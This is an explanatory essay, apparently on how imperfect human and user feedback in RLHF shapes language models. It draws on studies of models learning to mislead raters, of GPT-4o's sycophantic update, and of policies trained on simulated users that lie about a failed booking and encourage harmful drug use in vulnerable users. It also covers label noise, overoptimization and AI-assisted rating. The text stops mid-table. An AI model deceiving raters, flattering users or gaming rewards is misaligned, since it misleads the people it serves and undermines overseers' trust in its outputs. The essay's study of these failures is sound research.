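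A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous than a false one, because its proof will pass every check, whereas attempts to prove a false statement will all fail and probably reveal the mistake. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a related problem in a large release of mathematics papers by OpenAI. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

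When a formal statement is long, checking it again requires experts, who are scarce. The company Axiom Math has published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list, and considered the proof itself the best evidence that the statement was right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, because a wrong definition that left a real group off the list would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But if the theorem only requires every finite simple group to be on the list, it would still be true if a wrong definition added a group that doesn't belong there, and only a person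 who knows the subject would notice.

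## Outputs that persuade raters they are correct

Even raters who know a subject well notice some mistakes more easily than others. A program that crashes is obviously faulty, while an invented statistic in a fluent paragraph looks like any other fact. Training mostly removes the errors that raters catch, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones they miss.

### Selection for hidden errors

Suppose a policy's outputs contain 100 visible errors and 100 hidden ones. Raters catch 90% of the visible errors and 20% of the hidden ones, and each round of training removes those same percentages of each kind.

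| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Hidden errors | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Errors raters catch | 110 | 25 | 14 |
| Errors raters miss | 90 | 65 | 51 |
| Catch rate | 55% | 28% | 21% |

The catch rate halves in the first round, although the raters judge exactly as they did before. This can happen even if the policy isn't trying to deceive anyone. The policy has improved, and even the number of missed errors has fallen. But the errors raters catch fall by 77% while all errors fall by 55%, so counting only the errors they flag overstates the improvement.

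Training can also teach a policy to disguise errors instead of fixing them, because the policy earns a high reward whenever raters find nothing wrong. Suppose half of the 90 visible errors that disappear in the first round turn into hidden ones. The policy then makes 10 visible errors and 125 hidden ones, and the catch rate is 25%, close to the 28% that selection alone produces. But the number of missed errors rises from 90 to 101, whereas under selection alone it falls to 65. A team that knows only the catch rate can't tell whether training is leaving hidden errors in place or adding new ones. To find out, it needs gold labels on a random sample of outputs, including those that raters accepted.

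### Assertive wording

An output's wording partly determines how visible its errors are. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this on five models, which summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. The researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers then marked which outputs contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The rates below exclude refusals.

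| Style | Share that raters marked as factually wrong | Share that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Highly assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. They were most suspicious of the cautious outputs, which had the fewest errors, partly because these outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. Even if every flag was right, the raters caught only about 57% of the faulty cautious outputs and 9% of the faulty assertive ones.

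The researchers' own rates are imprecise. The 300 outputs covered five styles, so each rate is probably based on about 60 outputs, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But neither problem easily explains why they found eleven times as many faulty assertive outputs as the raters did.

Lack of time is a more likely explanation. The researchers asked raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them £0.60 per pair of outputs. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that allows less than three minutes to check two outputs for seven kinds of error.

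First impressions may also have affected how raters judged facts. In an earlier part of the study, raters sometimes saw an output that answered a different request. They flagged more factual errors in these outputs, even though being irrelevant doesn't make a fact false. A confident tone could have the opposite effect, making a good impression that leads raters to trust the facts more. Raters' scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, although this could partly be because better answers sound more assertive.

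If raters reward confidence, training on their labels should make a policy more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat model, which Meta trained with online human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs raters considered equally good. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in many other ways. A stronger test would compare one policy before and after training on human feedback.

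### An experiment with raters before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on two tasks. In the first, the policy answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the second, the policy wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of about 34 tests.

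The researchers started with small models, Llama 2 7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs. They first trained these to imitate good examples and then used reinforcement learning with one of three reward signals:

- For the questions, a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments.
- Also for the questions, a general reward model trained on votes from Arena.
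- For the programs, a reward for passing the two easiest tests in the set.

They chose the third signal because a pilot study had shown that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. The signal correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59. Raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63 and with actual correctness at 0.49.

Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python judged the programs. The researchers had hired 45 people for the answers and 20 for the programs, then dismissed those who did badly or cheated in a training phase. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which policy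 had produced an output.

| Reward signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after the policies were trained, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

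Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increases can't come from the trained policy failing on questions that are harder to judge. Each rate is based on roughly 100 outputs. The increases therefore have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and they are too large to be chance.

If correctness stayed exactly the same, the table also shows which mistakes became more common. Accepting a wrong output raises both approval and the error rate, while rejecting a correct one raises the error rate but lowers approval. For programs, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the additional mistakes were wrong programs that raters accepted. With the task-specific reward model, the error rate rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0. This implies that accepting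 wrong answers added about 11 points to the error rate and rejecting correct ones added about 5, so the correct answers from that policy had become less convincing.

The researchers considered two other explanations, but the data did not support either. The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% with the programs, so the increase was not limited to a few gullible raters. It also does not appear that raters made less effort on the trained policy's outputs. They used the full three minutes for answers from both policies, spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

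### How the outputs misled raters

Both versions of the question-answering policy invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. In one example, the trained version supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations containing economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The untrained version's errors were often easy to spot, for example when it defended one answer at the start of its argument and the other at the end. After training, the policy's arguments were more consistent.

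The programs closely match the example of visible and hidden errors. Raters often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained policy wrote less of it. Its faulty programs could also pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas the untrained policy's faulty programs typically failed the first one. In one case, the rater accepted a program from the trained policy that passed only 27% of the full set of tests and rejected one from the untrained policy that passed 58%.

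The trained policy's programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. This forced raters to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The harder-to-read code suggests that training disguised some errors and left others that were already hidden, but the researchers didn't count the two kinds separately.

Wen and colleagues also rewarded the policies for actual correctness and had raters judge 160 of the original 250 questions. The policies became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward signals were largely responsible for the original effect. The comparison is less informative for the questions, however, because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, which lowers the false positive rate even if raters didn't spot the error. The new reward took no account of the arguments,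 which became unconvincing, and many raters answered that they were unsure.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues described their method as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the code for the general reward model, the trained policy chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

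The code cut off each passage after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. When GPT-4o was given the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but never the passage, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Since the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, the main thing left for the policy to learn was how to sound convincing.

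Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 can't process such long inputs. They also told the policy to reason before answering and gave the reward model a more detailed prompt. With these changes, training raised the policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

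The critique reran only one of the three settings and had no people judge the outputs, so it doesn't show whether the corrected policy misled raters more or less than before. It also attributes the original problem entirely to the missing text, but another of its runs points to additional causes. That run kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the change of model or prompts must have made some difference. And since Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while correctness barely changed, a policy whose accuracy stays near chance could still have become more persuasive.

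Chandna and colleagues first posted the critique on an online forum in December 2025, with a reply from the original paper's side. The reply defends the flaws in the reward models as deliberate. They were meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and earlier research on supervising AI had also used judges who couldn't see the passage. The reply adds that shortening inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. It also points out that nobody prompted the policies to deceive or directly rewarded them for it, but concedes that what counts as unintended is debatable.

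Raters can't read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. At an ordinary reading speed, they would get through less than a fifth of the passage, but they could still look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. According to Chandna and colleagues, judges in the earlier research also had help, such as a tool that checked quotations. The original paper mentions neither the shortened passages nor the reward model's missing text, so its readers could not have known how far the training differed from normal practice.

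### What the experiment still shows

Raters accepted the trained policies' wrong outputs more often, on the same questions and with at least as much effort, and the critique doesn't affect that finding. But it casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such policies. For the question-answering task, the experiment gives little reason to think it would, because a normal reward model would have access to the text needed to judge the answer.

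The programming result is more robust. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most of the descriptions were complete, and the reward closely matched what raters checked. If raters check only a few simple cases, a policy trained on their verdicts gains little by getting the others right. That part of the result doesn't depend on a mistake in the code, although nobody has repeated the experiment without the cuts.

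It is also unclear how the false positive rate changes when training works well. Chandna and colleagues' corrected policy was still wrong 28% of the time, and those errors may have been harder to notice than those it made before training. Suppose the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wrong answers that raters accept would then fall from 24% of all outputs to 20%. The policy would be more reliable overall, but its remaining errors would be much harder to catch. If accuracy had stayed at 49%, wrong answers that raters accept would have risen to 36% of all outputs.

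Some other evidence suggests that RLHF encourages misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the evaluators' highest rating, an increase of 48%. On questions designed to test political neutrality, vague qualifiers rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by 6%, while unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) rose by about 4% each. These figures describe the wording of the responses, so they don't show whether people came to believe more false claims.

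### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that users had seemed to like. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to remove it on April 28. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

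The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of user feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

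Most of OpenAI's checks before the release came out well. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users and got positive results when it compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and product use with those of people on the old version. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in such a test too, just as held-out labels from biased raters can't be used to detect those raters' bias.

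Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off". The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI maintains that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behavior had warned that it was too sycophantic, and that managers approved the version because it made users return more often.

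The testers may have noticed the problem because they spent a long time with the model and compared its behavior with written principles. A single flattering answer gives a user little reason to complain. The pattern becomes clear only over many conversations, and some of the harm comes later, if the user acts on bad advice.

### How users differ from paid raters

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has given real products an incentive to mislead people. But they attribute this to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid raters, since the two groups work under very different conditions.

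| | Paid raters | Users |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge | Outputs that the developers select, often in pairs | One answer to their own request |
| Guidance | Written instructions and sometimes training | None |
| Share of outputs judged | Nearly all that they see | Very small, and mostly at moments of their choosing |
| Reason to be accurate | Pay and quality checks | None beyond their own interest in better answers |
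| Special knowledge | The instructions and any gold labels they receive as feedback | What they wanted and, sometimes, whether the answer worked |

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's AI assistant would react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and help with personal writing. Users rarely gave them to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalized the policy for refusing requests it should refuse.

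Han and colleagues combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting policies on real users. Giving the heart reward a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. The policy's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When they optimized the reward too strongly, the policy began ending messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often used hearts to end a conversation warmly, so the reward model had probably learned that a goodbye makes a heart more likely. A paid rater comparing two answers would have had no reason to prefer the one with a goodbye.

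Policies can also learn more harmful strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained policies on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the policy tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they learned of the error, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A paid rater who saw only the conversation would have missed the lie, which the full record would have revealed.

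In another scenario, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior, such as drug use, and rewarded the policy for giving it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the policy learned to recognize them from background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Sampling can easily miss this behavior, because a random check of 50 conversations would include none of these users 36% of the time. Language models played the users, so Williams and colleagues' experiments show what a policy can learn from such feedback but don't measure how many real people would give it.

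User feedback is more useful when it contains a specific correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints and corrections that people wrote during real conversations with chatbots. A language model classified 48% of them as applying to anyone with the same request. Many of the rest reflected personal wishes, as when someone asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan.

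The researchers also planted errors in good answers and asked two models to improve the answers, with and without simulated feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. The gains on real conversations were similar in size, but there the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with a human check (kappa of 0.24).

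Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger AI model compare the revisions. They looked at cases in which the larger model had fixed a planted error only when given feedback, so one revision was right and the other was still wrong. The AI judge preferred the correct revision just 55% of the time. A developer relying on that judge would have concluded that the corrections made almost no improvement.

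## What worse labels do to the reward model and the policy

Labeling errors affect the policy through training, and the harm depends on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors, which are equally likely to hurt any output, weaken what the reward model learns. Systematic errors consistently favor one kind of output, such as the more confident one, and can reverse what the reward model learns.

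### Random errors

Suppose careful raters would prefer A to B with probability p, but a random share e of the labels come out reversed. The share of labels that favor A is then

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With p at 88% and e at 20%, A wins 73% of the labels, and the fitted reward gap falls from about 2.0 to 1.0. A still gets the higher reward, as it would for any e below 50%.

Label errors shrink large reward gaps the most. If 20% of labels are reversed, even a far better output can't win more than 80% of its comparisons, so a reward gap of 4 shrinks to 1.3. A disastrous answer then scores only slightly lower than a merely bad one.

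More labels of the same kind help, but if a fraction e of them are reversed, detecting a preference takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many. This factor is 2.8 when 20% are reversed and 25 when 40% are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that corrects for reversed labels by subtracting their expected contribution to the loss and dividing by 1 − 2e. The correction requires knowing e, and it fails when e is 50%, because the labels then contain no information. It also assumes that every pair has the same error rate, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous requests.

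Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of random errors by reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data. The average reward gap halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. These results are roughly in line with the formula, which predicts 20% for a gap of 2 and 25% for very small gaps. Accuracy hardly changed at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, and random errors mostly preserve that order, so a team tracking accuracy alone could miss the shrinking gap.

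Worse labels may harm the policy more than the reward model's accuracy suggests. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with 25% random label noise stayed close to the clean baseline on two benchmarks. But *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites earlier research in which 10% more reversed labels could lower a policy's win rate by 30%.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half of the labels reversed, the models' picks were no better than random ones, although the scores of the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The correlation between score and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. A reward model trained on pure noise can therefore still push a policy toward longer answers.

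Even when extra labels help, the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best improvement a policy can get from M comparisons grows roughly with √(log M). On that curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons helps as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The pattern held, with a slightly worse fit, when they added Bradley-Terry noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. A large reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment covers only random errors.

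### Systematic errors

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. The fitted reward gap is 0.4 in favor of the wrong answer. Collecting more labels only reinforces the reward model's error, because a majority of 11 independent raters would choose the wrong answer 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 would choose it 98% of the time.

Removing random errors can make this worse. If 20% of those labels were also reversed at random, the wrong answer would win only 56% of them, and its lead would be 0.24. Making raters more consistent without helping them spot the mistake would raise that lead back to 0.4.

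Training methods that correct for random label errors can fail when the errors are systematic. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared labels reversed at random with labels reversed to favor shorter answers. Once 20% of the labels were reversed to favor shorter answers, a method with an explicit correction for noise did worse than ordinary DPO.

A policy can also adapt to a systematic error. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), an automatic checker rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. One policy learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task, so the error delayed training but didn't stop it. If a checker rejected every answer on a subject, the policy would learn nothing about that subject. Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous because it rewards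 the policy for producing them, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment with misleading programs.

A reward model's accuracy is an incomplete guide to the policy it will produce. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that errors in the reward can be harmful, harmless or helpful, depending partly on the starting policy and the training algorithm. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than highly accurate ones did. Metcalf and colleagues' simulated figures also did better at first with human labels than with ideal ones.

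### How an improving policy changes the errors

| Change in the outputs | Errors in the labels | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Closer in quality | Mostly random | Needs many more labels to learn small differences |
| Errors rarer, so raters may skim | Random in comparisons; systematic in pass/fail checks, where a missed error always counts as a pass | Penalizes errors too little |
| More specialized | Random if raters guess, systematic if they rely on length or tone | Learns little about correctness, or learns the raters' shortcut |
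| More persuasive, with better hidden errors | Systematic | Can score wrong answers above correct ones |

When two outputs are close in quality, a fixed bias can also reverse their order. If raters give confident wording an extra 0.4 points, a hedged answer that is otherwise 2 points better still leads by 1.6, but one that is only 0.25 points better loses by 0.15.

Wu's results also suggest that errors on close pairs matter a lot. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. Raters who can't see a difference would get about half of those labels right by guessing, so the experiment probably overstates the damage they would do. It more closely resembles a case where raters share a misleading shortcut.

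### When preference training stops helping

Before using preference labels, developers usually train a policy to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested what happens when both the demonstrations and the labels are unreliable.

In most of their experiments, small language models replaced people. One small model wrote the demonstrations, and another version of it chose the better of two answers. The researchers used these demonstrations and choices to train a larger model on math problems, database queries and safe instruction-following. A small model's mistakes come from faulty reasoning, so they tend to be systematic, unlike random label flips.

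On every task, the larger model outperformed the small model that had written its demonstrations. It still did much worse than when it learned from correct demonstrations, so the preference labels could have improved it a lot. Yet several rounds of DPO helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the policy worse. When the researchers instead used the answer key to choose the better math answers, DPO worked again.

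DPO penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, and the strength of this penalty was hard to set. The policy learned the mistakes in the comparisons when the penalty was weak, but couldn't change enough to unlearn the mistakes in the demonstrations when it was strong. Only a narrow range of penalties gave any improvement, and the improvement was small.

Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations:

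1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the requests in the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the rater to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the total per round.
5. Train a new policy from scratch on the updated demonstrations.

This method beat DPO in all four simulated settings, although it improved the policy by less than 10 percentage points in each. A wrong comparison adds one bad example to the data, but it doesn't push the policy away from a good answer as DPO can. The comparisons were still necessary, because performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations without using comparisons.

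The researchers then repeated the test with people under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. One worker, asked to explain the machine-learning method "random forest", described a forest in nature. Another worker later replaced that answer with a model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, label refinement again did better than DPO, which improved slowly with a strong penalty and leveled off with a weak one.

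The human test provides less evidence about raters who can't judge the outputs. Its results were most like those of the simulations with bad demonstrations and good comparisons, which suggests people could still compare these answers well in under a minute. The researchers collected DPO comparisons at only one penalty strength and reused them for the others. They didn't test training with a separate reward model, so it is unclear whether such training would fail in the same way.

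### Overoptimization

Training a policy against a reward model makes the reward model's errors matter more, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake. When this goes so far that the outputs get worse, researchers call it *overoptimization*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

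They described a policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of its outputs have changed. When they picked the best of n outputs, the true improvement was

d(α − βd),

where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly errors eat into it. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem.

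Random errors alone would not produce the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An output that scores 2 points above average will then have a true reward only 1 point above average, on average, because high scores come partly from lucky noise. Choosing higher-scoring outputs still improves the true reward, but by less than it improves the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

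Fresh labels help with this. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final score. Going from one round to four therefore adds twice as much as going from four to eight. This assumes that α and β stay the same, so the labels must remain equally useful as the policy improves.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, as did restarting the policy from its original version each time. Policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover, even with a new reward model.

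A fixed reward model again stood in for human raters, so fatigue and persuasive mistakes did not affect the labels. If real raters began making systematic errors in a later round, combining all the labels would carry those errors into every round after it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiment also leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people want.

### From biased labels to sycophancy

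*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how a bias in raters' choices changes a policy's behavior. For requests in which the user expresses a false belief, it compares answers that agree with the belief to answers that correct it.

If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the direction of the bias in the reward depends on the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer, not on the number of pairs where they usually prefer it. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time on nine pairs but only 1% of the time on a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

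Optimization can turn a modest preference among raters into common behavior in the policy. Suppose a policy agrees with false beliefs 10% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which gives that answer a reward advantage of 0.4. If all agreeing answers have the same advantage and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has strength 0.1, the ideal trained policy agrees 86% of the time. With a penalty of 0.4, it agrees 23% of the time. If the starting policy had initially agreed only 0.1% of the time, the trained policy would agree just 5% of the time under the weaker penalty.

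Answers that agree with the user don't all get the same reward. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy, even if answers that correct the user score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. As the number of candidate answers grew, picking the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

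Shapira and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the bias is stronger when the same person writes the request and judges the answers, because someone who shares the misconception will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. Raters at Anthropic and Meta judged answers to requests they had written themselves.

They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making it more common. In the example above, it is 0.4, which exactly cancels the advantage. Using the penalty requires a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a false belief, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers haven't trained a policy with this penalty.

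### Stale reward models and raters who can't tell

A reward model is *stale* when the policy's outputs have shifted away from those the reward model was trained on. Labels on the new outputs can fix this if the people or tests supplying them can still judge those outputs.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example without human raters. The researchers trained a language model to propose better ways of building and training other language models. Running every proposed experiment would have cost too much, so they had another language model predict the results from records of past experiments and used its predictions as the reward.

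With the original records, the predictor ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly at step 16 of training but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing, because training had favored proposals that the predictor overrated. In another version, the researchers periodically ran some of the highest-scoring proposals and added the results to the records, and the predictor still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at step 128.

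The policies had diverged by then, so part of the difference could come from the proposals. But when the researchers scored the same proposals at step 96 with both sets of records, accuracy was 61% with the updated records and 46% with the original ones.

One change to a training algorithm shows how the new results helped. The original predictor predicted a clear improvement, but in the real experiment the change made the model worse. The change's share of the relevant proposals rose from 30% to 79% without that result, but fell to 8% with it.

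When the researchers tested the highest-scoring proposals, the average improvement was 57% larger than when they tested the same number at random. A team collecting human feedback might likewise get more from fresh labels on high-scoring outputs, where overrated answers are most likely to influence training. The team would still need a random sample to estimate how often the policy is wrong overall.

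The fresh results in this experiment were real measurements, whereas raters' labels can be wrong. Raters who miss an error in the old outputs may miss it again in the new ones, and retraining the reward model on their labels will preserve the mistake. Comparing the reward model's scores, fresh labels and gold labels on the same new outputs can separate the reward model's errors from the raters'.

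| Problem | Reward model matches fresh labels | Fresh labels match gold labels | Effect of more labels from the same raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale reward model | Often not | Usually | Repairs the reward model |
| Raters guess | About half the time | About half the time | Little or none |
| Raters share a mistaken preference | Usually | Often not | Strengthens the mistake |

A team without gold labels can make only the first of these comparisons, so it can't tell a repaired reward model from one that has learned a mistake its raters share.

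## Giving raters AI assistance

An AI assistant might help raters catch errors that they miss because they lack time, knowledge or suspicion. But the assistant is sometimes wrong too, and raters who accept its mistaken verdicts can do worse than they would alone. Researchers call this acceptance *overreliance*. The common forms of assistance differ mainly in how much of the judging they leave to the rater.

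| Form of help | What the rater sees | What it makes easier | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved evidence | Search results and quotations | Finding the relevant facts | The sources are wrong or incomplete |
| Written critique | A list of possible errors in the output | Knowing where to look | It invents errors or leaves out real ones |
| Verdict with confidence | "Accurate" or "inaccurate", with a percentage | Deciding quickly | The rater copies a wrong verdict |
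| Debate | Two models arguing for opposite answers | Seeing the weak points of each answer | The wrong side argues better |
| Division of labor | Only the items the AI is unsure about | Saving time for hard items | Confident AI errors never reach a person |

### Evidence, verdicts and overreliance

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared several of these forms on one task at Google DeepMind. Raters checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. The gold label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three people specially trained in fact-checking.

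The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence.

On its own, the AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Raters recruited online, who could search the web but had no assistant, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. They did better than the AI only where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those 280 sentences, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the raters' verdicts there and the AI's everywhere else raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff on the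 same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

They then showed different parts of the assistant's report to separate groups of about 70 raters each. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 hard sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
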